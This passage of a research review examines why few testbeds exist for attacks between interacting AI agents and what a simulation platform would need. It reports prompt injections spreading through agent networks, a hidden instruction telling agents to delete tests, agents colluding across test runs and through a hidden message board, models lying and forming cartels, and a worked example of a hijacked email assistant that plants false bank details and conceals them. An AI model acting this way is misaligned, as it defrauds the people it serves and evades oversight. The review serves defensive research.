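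Shapira and colleagues defend their study on other grounds, arguing that one realistic example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, and that publicly deployed agents will inevitably meet people who try to break them. They also point out that Moltbook, the social network for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch. Many agents can therefore already meet strangers, regardless of the security advice.

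Friendly Fire also has a real precedent. In May 2026, news broke that the maintainer of a Java testing library had hidden an instruction in it for AI agents to delete tests and code. This attack was much cruder than Friendly Fire, and Claude Code caught it, but some other agents did not.

These replies show that the failures are possible outside a laboratory, but not that they are common. The chance of a destructive conflict is the chance that agents have incompatible tasks, multiplied by the chance that they then fight. Anthropic's figures measure only the second chance, since its agents had incompatible tasks in every run. If only one in a thousand pairs of real tasks is incompatible, even Sonnet 4.6 might rarely get into a destructive conflict.

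A testbed could do more with the second part by changing one condition at a time. In one set of runs, the experimenter could tell the agents about each other at the start. In others, the experimenter could remove their power to disable accounts or give them the name of a human to contact. If one sentence in the instructions prevents most of the fighting, companies have a simple remedy. If the agents still fight, companies would have a strong reason to limit what each agent can do to the others.

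### What fixed roles would hide

Suppose a testbed labels the wholesaler's security agent as the defender for the whole run. A fraudster hijacks the agent through an email it inspects, and it suspends the billing agent. The test might record this as a successful defence because no money reached the fraudster, although the company can no longer pay anyone. The label can be misleading even when nobody hijacks the defender. In one case, a defender's new passwords ended up in a log the attacker could read.

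Permanently labelling an agent as the attacker causes a similar mistake. In *AgentTrap*, CAI and PentestAgent broke into the real application in 11 of 12 runs with no defence and in 5 of 12 with the adaptive decoy. The other six tools hardly changed, going from 35 of 36 to 33 of 36. Most of the overall fall, from 95.8% to 79.2%, therefore came from two attacking tools that were easy to trick. A company that saw only the overall figures might think its application had become harder to break into, although it had the same flaw throughout. Better-designed attackers would remove most of the benefit.

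Fixed roles also make it hard to test whether agents notice that another agent has become an attacker. Anthropic came close to testing this by giving an agent reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. It did not warn the agent that any source might be unreliable, but the agent could compare the reports. Across runs, as the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy on route decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But within each run, the source lied at a constant rate. The wholesaler's billing agent would face a harder problem if an email assistant that had been honest for months began to lie.

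The turf war would cause the most trouble for such a testbed because it has no attacker to label, which makes an attack success rate meaningless. PEAR and TAMAS include runs without an attack, but if one agent sabotaged another in such a run, the score would show only that the team had failed at its task.

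## Why have so few of these testbeds been built?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from people who built or ran something and can describe the obstacles they overcame. Researchers who gave up rarely publish their reasons. An explanation is called "documented" here if someone reports that the obstacle harmed their own work, "inferred" if the obstacle clearly exists but its effect on the number of testbeds is deduced, and "conjectured" if the explanation is only plausible.

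### Divided research and incompatible tests

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe multi-agent security as neglected and scattered across disciplines. Game theorists have studied how to defend against an attacker who observes and responds, and Los Angeles airport has used one such model. Cryptographers have long studied how to keep a distributed system working when some of its members send false information, but their models don't cover agents that communicate in ordinary language. AI security researchers have mostly studied one model at a time. The field had no name until a workshop in 2023. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, citing recent surveys, find that security benchmarks, cyber ranges and AI agents have developed largely in isolation from one another.

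The claim that this division causes the shortage is an inference, but the environments compared earlier support it. Each field seems to have built the part of a testbed it already understood, since the only environment with a defender that adapts, CybORG, comes from network security, and those with several AI agents in the target come from research on language models.

A second explanation is that researchers have no standard way to connect an agent to a test. In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) points out that reinforcement learning has had a common interface for years, while each study of AI attackers used its own scenarios, which often stayed private. In *AgentBeats*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) call the missing interface the root problem. They argue that most benchmarks come with a fixed harness designed around a language model, so testing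 an agent with a different design takes a lot of extra work.

*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains that the work of connecting an agent normally grows with the number of benchmarks, but with a shared interface, its developers do the work once. Connecting 20 agents to ten testbeds takes 200 integrations without a shared interface and 30 with one, because each agent and each testbed is connected to the interface only once.

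The problem is well documented, but it should lead to many incompatible testbeds rather than few testbeds. The same is true of the lack of an agreed definition of success. Even within *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, success meant capturing flags on two platforms and fully controlling machines on the third. These problems better explain why results are hard to compare than why so few testbeds exist, though they may discourage builders a little, since a testbed that is hard to connect to will have fewer users.

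### What it takes to run one

A researcher who wants a realistic network can build it or rent it. Heckel considered building one in GNS3, an open-source network simulator, but decided against it because he would have had to build each scenario from scratch, and anyone repeating the experiment would have needed the equipment to host it. Heckel instead used retired practice machines from Hack The Box and recommended that others do the same. For a modest subscription, researchers can all use the same targets without having to maintain them.

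Renting also has drawbacks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacker built on Claude Opus 4.5 ten times in Dante, a Hack The Box network with 15 machines and 27 flags. Eight of the runs ended early with at most one flag because the connection dropped or a tool froze. The best run captured eight flags. Averaging all ten results would have badly underestimated the attacker.

Worse, the platform doesn't let researchers collect logs from its machines or install their own agents on them, so they can't add a defender. The most convenient way to get a realistic network therefore rules out the interaction between attackers and defenders that a testbed for interdependent attacks has to study. This obstacle is documented, and it led Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues to move to other platforms.

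Rented platforms can also close. When Hack The Box shut Battlegrounds, which hosted the attack-and-defence matches described earlier, every benchmark that depended on it became impossible to reproduce. Researchers mostly rent their models too, and the company that provides a model can change or withdraw it. Attacks developed against one model often fail against another, so a baseline may mean little a few months later. But none of the studies discussed so far reports abandoning a testbed because a model changed, so this part of the explanation is conjecture.

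Long runs cause problems even when the network works. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran sessions of about four to 22 hours on the two CYBER RANGES networks. After about eight hours, an agent's record of its own work approached the limit of what the model could read at once. The harness then summarised the older messages and lost passwords and notes, so the agent searched machines it had already searched. Saving the main findings to files reduced this loss but didn't end it. Agents also sometimes stopped until a person told them to continue, so somebody had to watch them.

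The fees for using the models look more manageable, at least for short runs. In the one-hour MHBench experiments, the defenders cost between $1.31 and $63 per run, and the most expensive setup used 30 separate defenders. A hundred runs of that setup would cost $6,300, plus the attacker's fees. Time is a bigger obstacle. Repeating the 12-hour defended run 20 times on one network would take ten days if nothing broke, and a reliable comparison might need more repeats. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran most of their defended conditions only once, and the cost may be one reason.

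### Refusals and fear of misuse

A testbed needs an attacker, and many models are trained to refuse requests to attack. Heckel looked into ways around refusals but never needed them for the large models. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3 405B refused to attack the practice machines, and the companies hosting the models sent no warnings about suspicious activity. One small model refused several times, even though it had been trained specifically for cybersecurity. In 2026, Opus 4.6 attacked a network for 22 hours in a single session.

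Developers can also use less restricted versions of their own models. According to Anderson, OpenAI used models with "reduced cyber refusals" in the 2026 tests during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stricter filters may make it harder for outsiders to get models that will carry out attacks in future. Anderson describes filters on Claude Fable that are meant to block every request in the highest-risk domains. Refusals by some models are documented, but it is only conjecture that they have stopped anyone from building a testbed.

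Fear of misuse is a slightly better supported explanation. Heckel wrote in 2024 that open infrastructure for testing AI attackers was scarce partly because the same code might help criminals attack real targets. Heckel's account is informed, but it doesn't name a developer who withheld a testbed for that reason. Heckel discusses one group that kept its attack code private, but also cites an argument that releasing it would have posed little risk.

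Withholding has clearly not kept attack tools scarce, since Pasquini and colleagues could reconstruct ten open-source ones for their 2026 experiments. If fear of misuse were the main cause of the testbed shortage, we would expect developers to withhold attack tools at least as often as testbeds. Fear of misuse is therefore an inferred explanation at best, and it probably mattered more in 2024 than it does now.

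### Do the missing testbeds exist in private?

Suitable testbeds may already exist, but their owners don't share them. The best evidence is Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), which describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and became active every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent each other messages, scheduled meetings, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. They had been interacting for weeks by the time of the tests.

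In one test, a single message led six agents, one after another, to disclose private data and pass the message on. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls, which were charged to the people the agents worked for. In another test, an attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. In a third test, the attacker ran three fake accounts that vouched for one another, so cautious agents that tried to check a false claim ended up asking the attacker.

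This platform has more of the seven properties than any environment in the earlier table. It has many agents, a compromise can spread between them, victims become carriers, and the agents have ordinary tasks. A small fraction of the agents also began to behave more securely, which limited how far attacks spread. However, Microsoft Research presents case studies without controlled comparisons. It says only that the flood of model calls "possibly" kept agents from other tasks, so it apparently didn't measure how much the attack disrupted ordinary work. Outsiders also can't rerun the tests, because the platform is internal.

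Commercial range operators have private environments too. CYBER RANGES supplied Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues with scenarios that aren't public, and its non-disclosure rules kept the names of the machines out of the paper. Keeping scenarios private helps prevent agents from looking up solutions. On Dante, one team of agents reached 19 flags partly by finding published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14 as legitimate. But the CYBER RANGES scenarios were conventional networks, and the researchers had to supply the AI attacker and defender themselves. Making those scenarios public would therefore make realistic networks easier to get, but it would not provide AI agents for an attacker to deceive.

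It is harder to tell what testbeds the AI companies have. They publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no multi-agent evaluations. The exceptions were some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Claude models in that test lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds, but it covers business conduct, not attacks on software. The lack of other published results is weak evidence that the companies have few testbeds for such attacks, since they might also choose not to publish security results.

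Two disclosures describe tests that became multi-agent by accident. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. Some used accounts that other agents had created. The next day, OpenAI described how its agents had coordinated through a hidden message board during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for those tests. Anderson describes both incidents as agents colluding in settings meant to be independent.

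These accidents suggest that the best-equipped organisations had not already studied such behaviour thoroughly in private. However, one team may have had a good testbed while another ran the tests that went wrong. Governments may also have classified ranges that outsiders cannot assess. Private environments are documented at Microsoft and CYBER RANGES, but it is conjecture that any laboratory or government has one with all seven properties.

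### Two attempts to fill the gap

AgentBeats tries to solve the interface problem by turning the test into an agent, a judge that sets the task and scores the result. Every participant communicates through two existing standards, one for passing tasks between agents and one for using tools, so designers can change a test without anyone rebuilding the agents that take it.

Liu and colleagues report that the project's five-month open competition drew 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to be tested. In their study of coding agents, the new method agreed with published results and filled in some missing head-to-head comparisons. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the research centre Berkeley RDI, announced the winners of the competition's first phase in February. The centre reported that the second phase had reached its fourth round by late May.

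But a common interface doesn't require attackers or defenders to adapt. A judge agent can run a fixed test on a single target as easily as a long contest between attackers and defenders, and the total of 298 doesn't show how many do the latter. A related contest, Berkeley RDI's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit*, is more relevant because its entrants build agents that attack other software, including AI agents. The contest, now closed to submissions, takes its tasks from publicly disclosed flaws, so it mainly tests whether the attacker can find and exploit a known weakness.

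Judge agents also give attackers a new target. A security test built on AgentBeats would have to guard against injections that fool the judge. AgentDojo avoids this risk by not using a language model for scoring.

The more ambitious attempt is *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its centrepiece, the Arena, will be a physical space in which AI agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. This design resembles the wholesaler more closely than any of the public environments compared earlier.

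The plans also address some faults in earlier tests. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March to find a builder, proposes scoring agents on both usefulness and security, so an agent that protects its data by never dealing with anyone would score badly. ARIA has set aside £10 million for the Arena and proposes a £1 million grand prize each season. It also asks for the new code to be open source and for the results and transcripts eventually to be public, which would help with the problem of private environments.

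However, the Arena was not yet running at the start of December 2026. ARIA had published an initial specification and chosen three partners (Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design). It had also funded short exploratory projects, including some on the Arena's design, and it lists several of the projects as complete. The planned opening has slipped from the third quarter of 2026, in an archived ARIA call, to October in the March request and now to early 2027.

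A delay in such a well-funded project suggests that these environments are hard to build, but the plans also seem to have grown. In March, ARIA planned to build a digital Arena first and add physical equipment later. The version due in 2027 is a physical space from the start.

Even when it opens, the Arena will be a competition rather than an experiment. ARIA explicitly doesn't promise fairness in hardware or computing budgets, and doesn't require teams to use a particular agent design. If one red team beats a company that another failed to beat, the reason could be its strategy, its model or its budget. To find out which, researchers would have to rerun the contest with only one of these changed. The Arena could reveal many new kinds of failure, but researchers may need a second, more controlled environment to explain them.

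The March request also raises the problem of legal risk, which the researchers' accounts barely mention. ARIA expects people to attack the Arena itself, for example by breaking out of its sandbox or stealing other teams' strategies. It is willing to explore shared liability or a "safe harbour" to protect the operator from the consequences of participants' actions, but warns that this may not be possible. A small university group that invited strangers to attack its servers would probably have no such backer. This may have deterred some builders, though that is still conjecture.

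### Which obstacles matter most?

Even cheap testbeds are missing, which helps to rank the explanations. A text-only environment with three agents, an attacker that learns and a defender that remembers needs no realistic network and no 12-hour runs. Jain and colleagues gave a defender memory just by letting it keep the conversation. Yet the multi-agent testbeds PEAR, TAMAS and ACIArena still lack a defender that adapts. Cost and fragile infrastructure don't explain this very well. The ranking below is a judgement, and the top two explanations are close.

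1. **Divided research.** This explains the cheap gaps as well as the expensive ones, because a researcher who thinks of security as a test of one model may never consider adding a second side that learns. More money would not fix this unless it brought the fields together.
2. **The subject is new.** Until recently, there were few capable agents to put in a testbed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that AI agents went from solving 6% of standard hacking puzzles to over 75% within 20 months. Of the three models they tried as attackers, only Opus 4.6 could sustain long attacks on all their platforms. That novelty caused part of the shortage is an inference, but if it is right, some of the shortage will disappear without any special effort.
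3. **The cost and fragility of long runs.** For testbeds with working machines, this probably belongs first. It is also the best documented obstacle.
4. **Private ownership.** This explains why outsiders can't use some of the best environments. It can't explain why universities haven't built simpler ones.
5. **No common interface or definition of success.** AgentBeats drew hundreds of tests once an interface existed, which suggests that the interface matters. But most of the earlier benchmarks managed without one.
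6. **Closed platforms and changing models.** The loss of Battlegrounds was real, but it is one case, and it destroyed the ability to repeat old experiments more than the ability to start new ones.
7. **Refusals and fear of misuse.** Researchers have found capable models that will attack and open-source tools to run them. These obstacles could move up the list if AI companies restrict access to their strongest models for security research.

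## What would a simulation platform have to represent?

A researcher who gets past these obstacles still has to decide what the platform will keep track of. Game theory has a model that covers much of the list, the partially observable stochastic game. "Stochastic" means that chance affects what happens next, and "partially observable" means that no player sees everything. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define the game by seven parts. For the wholesaler, they would be:

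1. A set of agents: the fraudster's attacking agent, the email assistant, the billing agent and the security agent.
2. A set of possible states. A state is everything true at one moment, such as what each supplier record contains and which senders the security agent has blocked.
3. The probability of starting in each state.
4. The actions open to each agent, such as sending an email, changing a record or paying an invoice.
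5. The observations each agent can make. The billing agent sees the supplier record but not the email that changed it.
6. A rule for what happens next, written P(*s*′, *o* | *s*, *a*). This is the chance that, if the state is *s* and the agents take actions *a*, the next state is *s*′ and the agents observe *o*.
7. A reward for each agent, which expresses its goal.

At each stage, every agent chooses an action at the same time. A rule then determines the next state and what each agent observes. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward.

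This game is easy to define but very hard to solve, because a complete plan has to name an action for every sequence of observations an agent might make. With only two actions and two possible observations, there are 32,768 plans for a game of four stages and over two billion for five. Bernstein and colleagues tested a game of about this size, in which two computers share a communication channel. On a machine with 2 GB of memory, checking every plan was feasible for three stages, and their better method worked for four. Computers have improved since, but an email assistant can observe any text, which makes the number of plans far larger. A platform for AI agents can therefore run the game many times but can't work out the best attack, so a defence that survives a thousand runs might still fail against a plan that no run tried.

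Security researchers often model an attack as a game between two players. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) models one attacker and one defender on a network. Its state covers each machine's settings, vulnerabilities and defences, and whether the attacker controls it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. That doesn't fit the wholesaler, whose own defence can block all its payments even when the fraudster gains nothing. A platform would need to give each agent its own reward and score the company's losses separately.

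### What AI agents add to the model

The textbook game assumes that players remember everything they have observed. AI agents don't, as when the harness in the long cyber-range runs summarised old messages and lost passwords. Other agents may also be able to write to an agent's memory. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, has a formal model that deals with this by giving each agent a memory and a rule for updating it:

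new memory = update(old memory, observation, last action)

action = decide(new memory, observation)

Once memory is part of the state, an attacker can corrupt it, a defender can clean it, and an experimenter can save a copy.

The platform also needs to record which agents influence which others. *PropGuard* (2026), which tries to stop attacks from spreading through a group of agents, maps which agents each one can message and records every agent's state and messages in each round. An experimenter can see from this which agents could have influenced which others, but not which ones did. To show that, the platform would have to link each action to the messages, files and memories that led to it. Otherwise it would miss the email assistant's influence on the billing agent, which passes through the supplier record without any message.

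Goals are harder to represent. The rewards in the textbook game never change, but a compromised assistant may start working for the fraudster. The platform should store both the goal the company assigned to each agent and the goal the agent now seems to pursue. A language model has no setting that records its current goal, so the platform has to estimate it. One way is to give a test request to a copy of the agent, which keeps the test out of the original's memory, and then delete the copy.

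It also helps to record where a harmful goal came from. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish goals that a human operator sets, goals that emerge from an agent's training, and mixtures of the two. The damage may look the same in each case, but a goal set by an operator may call for stricter access controls, and one that emerged from training may call for different training.

### The rest of the specification

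Memory, influence and changing goals are three items of the specification. Seven others follow, and leaving out any of them would distort the results.

Topology determines which agents an attack can reach. The platform has to represent links through shared files and accounts as well as messages, and it has to let them change during a run, because blocking a sender removes a link and starting a helper agent adds some. In the team set-up that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used on their larger networks, the main attacking agent decided how many helpers to create. But Yang and colleagues found that 42 of 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems kept the set of agents fixed. Without a topology, every agent can reach every other, so a payload that should almost never reach the payment agent might appear to infect most of the company.

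Each side should also have only the information it would have in reality. In *CyGym* (2025), an earlier network simulator by Lanier and Vorobeychik, the attacker knows which machines it has taken over, but the defender doesn't. A defender that could see which machines were compromised would never waste time on false alarms, so the simulation would overstate how well it performs.

A platform must also let the attacker change what the defender sees. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026), a position paper on teams of drones and aircraft, argues that designers usually treat uncertainty as random noise and expect the errors to average out. An adversary's falsehoods may not average out, because the adversary can bias them all in the same direction. An agent that learns from them may get worse with experience. For example, a fraudster could send a hundred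 odd but harmless requests until the security agent learns to ignore odd requests. The paper reports no experiment, but a platform could run one by comparing the effects of planted errors with those of the same number of random errors.

The platform would have to represent differences in speed, which the textbook game leaves out by giving every agent one move per stage. On MHBench, the smaller model alias2-mini finished its first round of defences in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15. An attacker that strikes after ten minutes might find that alias2-mini has finished this round and Opus 4.6 has not, but a simulator with equal turns would treat the two defenders as equally fast.

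Learning also happens at different speeds. An agent's memory can change in seconds, staff might change a rule the next day, and the company might switch models after several months. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that an exploit can lie dormant until some condition triggers it, and may never show up in the agents' messages. The platform needs to be able to skip quiet periods, or its runs will end too soon to catch such attacks.

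Shared model weaknesses make safeguards less independent than they look. Suppose two agents must both approve a payment, and fraudulent requests fool each of them 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a fraud 1% of the time. If they run the same model and always make the same mistakes, both approve it 10% of the time, and a simulator that draws a separate random number for each agent would understate the rate of approved fraud tenfold. To avoid this error, the simulator would have to record which models, instructions and sources of information the agents share. Only 32 of the 44 evaluations reported which models they used.

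The platform should also represent human operators. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) counts them among the defenders and lists users, who may be careless, separately. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that people who supervise AI tools often suffer from alert fatigue or trust the AI's advice too much. If the platform leaves people out, "ask a human" looks like a perfect defence with no drawbacks. Even a crude simulated reviewer would correct this. If the reviewer can check 20 requests a day and the security agent sends 60, then 40 must wait or the reviewer must rush.

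A platform has to simulate ordinary work so that researchers can measure how much a defence disrupts that work. In a case study that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues present, agents wrote computer games together while a program reworded every message between them to destroy any hidden signals. The number of fully successful games fell from 15 in 50 to three or four, depending on the method, and some hidden channels survived.

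*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform that trains network defenders in a simulator and tests them on an emulated copy of a network. Artificial clients supply the work. They arrive at random, use the network's services for a while and leave. The simulated wholesaler would also need invoices with due dates and suppliers who complain when they aren't paid.

Finally, the logs have to be complete enough to trace causes. Twenty of the 44 evaluations recorded full traces, but only one of these had an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Yang and colleagues point out that even such a graph doesn't prove what caused a failure, so experimenters also need to rerun the attack or remove parts of it. The platform should save its whole state regularly so they can go back to any point, change one thing and continue.

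Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that agents often borrow a person's account or a shared one, so an ordinary log can't show which agent acted. They also note that dependency graphs can take up an enormous amount of storage. A testbed can easily solve the first problem, because the experimenter's log can give every agent its own identity even if they share an account inside the simulated company. The agents must not have access to that log, or an attacker might find passwords in it, as happened with the monitoring system in the cyber range. CSLE sends its management traffic over a separate network, and its monitoring adds only about 6% to the processor load.

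### One round of the simulation

The loop below combines these items. Unlike in the textbook game, agents can act at different times and actions can take different amounts of time.

```
ROUND (one working day)

save the world, links, memories and pending events
add the day's ordinary work

while events remain today:
    take the earliest event and move the clock to it

    if an action finishes:
        if the agent has permission:
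            change the world and links by the next-state rule
        log the action, its effects and the inputs behind it

    if an agent is due to act:
        observation = what this agent can see now
        memory      = update(memory, observation, last action)
        action      = decide(memory, observation, instructions)
        schedule the end of the action and the agent's next turn

for each agent:
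    test a copy to estimate the agent's current goal
score the company's losses and its finished work
let each side change its strategy if it is due to learn
start the next round from this state
```

We can run the wholesaler through two rounds, with a clerk who can check 20 requests a day.

On Monday ten invoices arrive, including one for £8,000 from a paper supplier. At 9 a.m. the attacking agent asks the email assistant to change the paper supplier's bank details. The assistant refuses, and the attacking agent stores the refusal in its memory. At 11 a.m. the attacking agent tries a different request, and the assistant writes a false account number into the supplier record and a note in its own memory that the account is verified.

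At noon the security agent reads the logs and notices two requests about the same supplier. It deletes both emails and blocks the sender, but it doesn't check the record. At 4 p.m. the billing agent pays all ten invoices, and £8,000 goes to the fraudster.

In the tests at the end of the round, the copy of the assistant vouches for the false account, while the copy of the billing agent behaves normally. The attacker knows the fraud worked because the money has arrived. The company sees only ten completed payments. Both sides then learn from what they saw. The attacking agent notes which request succeeded and how quickly the company blocked the sender, and the security agent decides to hold all future changes to bank details for the clerk.

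On Tuesday there are ten more invoices, including one for £5,000 from the paper supplier. The attacking agent uses new addresses to send 40 requests to change other suppliers' bank details, and the security agent holds them all. Two suppliers really have changed banks, but their requests are queued behind the 40 false ones, so the billing agent can't pay them. The paper supplier writes to ask where Monday's money is. The assistant finds its note, replies that the payment went to the verified account, and tells nobody else. At 4 p.m. the billing agent pays seven invoices correctly and sends £5,000 to the fraudster.

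None of Tuesday's 40 requests succeeded, so the attack success rate for the day was zero. The company still lost £5,000 and failed to pay two suppliers on time.

To find out why, the experimenter restores Tuesday morning's saved state and changes one thing at a time. If the experimenter corrects the false record but leaves the assistant's note, the £5,000 goes to the right account. Erasing only the note leads the assistant to pass the supplier's complaint to the clerk, but 42 other requests are ahead of it. The clerk won't reach it until Thursday, so the fraudster still gets the money. The false record therefore caused Tuesday's loss, and the note would have mattered only later in the week. With live models, the experimenter would have to repeat each version many times.

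### How realistic should it be?

The same loop can run at different levels of realism. The "decide" step can be a table of probabilities or a live language model, and the next-state rule can be a few lines of code or a network of working machines.

| | Abstract simulation | Emulated network with live models | Copy of a production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | Rules and probabilities | AI agents on working machines in a test network | A company's own software and settings on virtual machines |
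| Time per action | Milliseconds | Often minutes | Often minutes |
| Main costs | Estimating the probabilities | Model fees, long runs and staff time | Building the copy and keeping it up to date |
| Known problem with transfer | Abstract actions may have no counterpart on real machines | Results change with the model, harness and network | Results may still fail on the live system |

Hammar reports that an attack or a defensive change can take several minutes on an emulated network and milliseconds in a simulator. A million actions would take nearly four years at two minutes each, but only 33 minutes at two milliseconds each. Learning in an abstract simulator can still require a lot of time or memory. On a network of 20,000 devices, Lanier and Vorobeychik found that other learning methods ran out of memory or became far slower than theirs, which considers only a few promising devices at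 each step.

It is less clear how well results from abstract simulators transfer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the short lists of actions in these simulators don't carry over to real infrastructure. Hammar's results seem to contradict this, because defenders trained in the simulator did almost as well on the emulated network. The defenders handled four tasks, such as deciding when to block traffic or restore a server.

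However, Hammar had estimated the simulator's probabilities from measurements of that same emulated network, and the attackers there also chose from a fixed list of actions. The results are good evidence that a simulator can transfer when someone has fitted it to a particular system, but much weaker evidence about attacks written in ordinary language, which have no short list of possible moves.

Running live models on emulated machines removes that limit, but results can fail to transfer from one emulated network to another. As a defender, alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 on MHBench but made almost no difference on the technology company's network.

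A copy of a production system, often called a digital twin, should reduce this problem because it runs the company's own software and settings. Hammar ran copies with up to 64 machines on one large server, so hardware isn't the main obstacle. But a copy goes out of date whenever the company changes the original, and it doesn't include the company's customers or staff. Hammar's example networks also appear to have been research designs, not copies of a working company's network, and Hammar didn't try the trained defenders on a live system for safety reasons.

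Researchers sometimes test on live systems. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a group of attacking agents that worked on a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human testers. Such a test is as realistic as possible, but researchers can't restore the whole network to its earlier state and run the test again with one thing changed. The test also needs strict limits to protect the people who use the network.

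### Using a cheap simulator to choose expensive tests

A platform could combine the levels by using a simulator to decide which cases deserve an expensive run. By Hammar's count, only five of 19 platforms for training automated defenders have both a simulator and an emulated network. Ten have only a simulator and four only emulation. (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe CybORG as having both, while Hammar lists it as a simulator, so the count may be slightly low.)

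CSLE works in a loop. It builds an emulated copy of the target network, runs attacks on it, and uses the measurements to fit a simulator. It then trains a defender in the simulator and tests it on the copy. If the defender does badly, CSLE collects more data and repeats the process. A platform for the wholesaler could use a similar loop to select attacks:

1. Run a few dozen attacks with live models and record how often each step succeeds, such as the assistant changing a record after one refusal.
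2. Put these rates into an abstract simulator.
3. Simulate 10,000 variations of the company, with different links, permissions, defences and amounts of work.
4. Choose 40 for live runs. Twenty could be those with the largest predicted losses, and ten those where a small change in the rates makes a large difference. The last ten should be random.
5. Compare the live results with the predictions, correct the simulator and repeat.

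The random cases are meant to catch problems that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator in which changing a password simply works would never predict that the new password might leak through a log, so it would never select a case to look for that leak. Ten random cases aren't many, though. If a hidden problem affects 5% of the variations and a single run is enough to reveal it, ten random runs have a 40% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance requires 45 runs.

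The simulator's own errors also limit what it can be used for. Hammar proves a bound on how far the simulator's predicted reward can be from the true one:

error ≤ αγβ ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here α measures how far the simulator's probabilities are from the true ones, β is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With β = 1 and Hammar's value of γ = 0.99, total reward can't exceed 100. If the simulator misplaces half a percentage point of probability at every step, then α = 0.01 and the bound is 99, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

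Hammar accepts that the bound is conservative, and also measured the effect of errors directly by giving the simulator the wrong value for the attacker's chance of success in one task. Small errors noticeably changed the simulator's predicted reward, but defenders trained with the wrong value did nearly as well on the emulated network. If this holds more widely, a simulator may be good enough for choosing between options even when its forecasts are wrong. In that case, the platform should use the simulator to pick cases, and estimate the size of the losses only from live runs. The 30 cases chosen for their predicted results are not a fair sample, so their average would not show how often attacks succeed in general.

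### Should it simulate institutions too?

The wholesaler's losses depended partly on rules that are not in any computer. If a clerk had been required to phone the supplier on a known number before anyone could change a bank account, the fraud might have failed whichever models the company used. The losses also depended on how soon the bank could freeze a payment and who was allowed to switch off a security rule.

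Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers of AI focus too much on flaws in models and neglect the people and organisations around them. They want policy experts and specialists in the relevant field to join the technical testers, and testing to start by asking whether the project needs AI at all. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly treat a phishing attack on a developer as part of the same threat as an attack on an agent. They also ask whether staff have the time and authority to review what agents produce.

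A simulation could test an institution's rules separately from the agents that follow them. An experimenter could keep the rule about phoning suppliers fixed while changing the models and the clerk's workload between runs. If the rule works in every run, it may still protect the company after a change of model.

Information can also change as it passes through an institution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a small experiment in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An incident report that passes from an agent to a ticket, then to a manager and then to a bank might lose details in the same way, though current models would probably lose fewer.

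The main objection is that nobody knows how to simulate people accurately. A language model playing a clerk doesn't get tired or work limited hours, and it may be easier or harder to fool than a real clerk. Each simulated institution also adds parameters that the experimenter has to guess, and with enough guesses a simulation can produce almost any result. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework but no measurements showing that broader tests find more problems.

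I think these objections apply more to elaborate simulated societies than to simulated institutions in general. A platform could start with simple rules, such as who must approve a payment, how many requests a clerk can check and how long the bank takes to respond. The company can take most of these details from its own records. The platform would need a language model to play the clerk only when the result depends on whether an attacker can persuade the clerk. The company could compare that model's responses with those of its staff in fraud drills.

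## How could its results be measured and trusted?

On the simulated Tuesday, the attack success rate was zero, yet the wholesaler lost £5,000 and left two suppliers unpaid. The rate also describes only one attacker against one defender, which is a weakness when both sides adapt. The same security agent might let one fraudster succeed in 2% of attempts and the next in 40%, so a company that knows only the first figure can't tell how safe it is.

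Comparisons of success rates can also mislead when one attacker gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method succeeded if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the rival had only one response. To show the effect of repetition, they sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, with no attack method and at a setting that makes the answers very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An adaptive attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds has the same advantage, so a testbed should report the success rate after each number of attempts.

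Errors in the scoring can also make two equally safe systems look different. If a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, then

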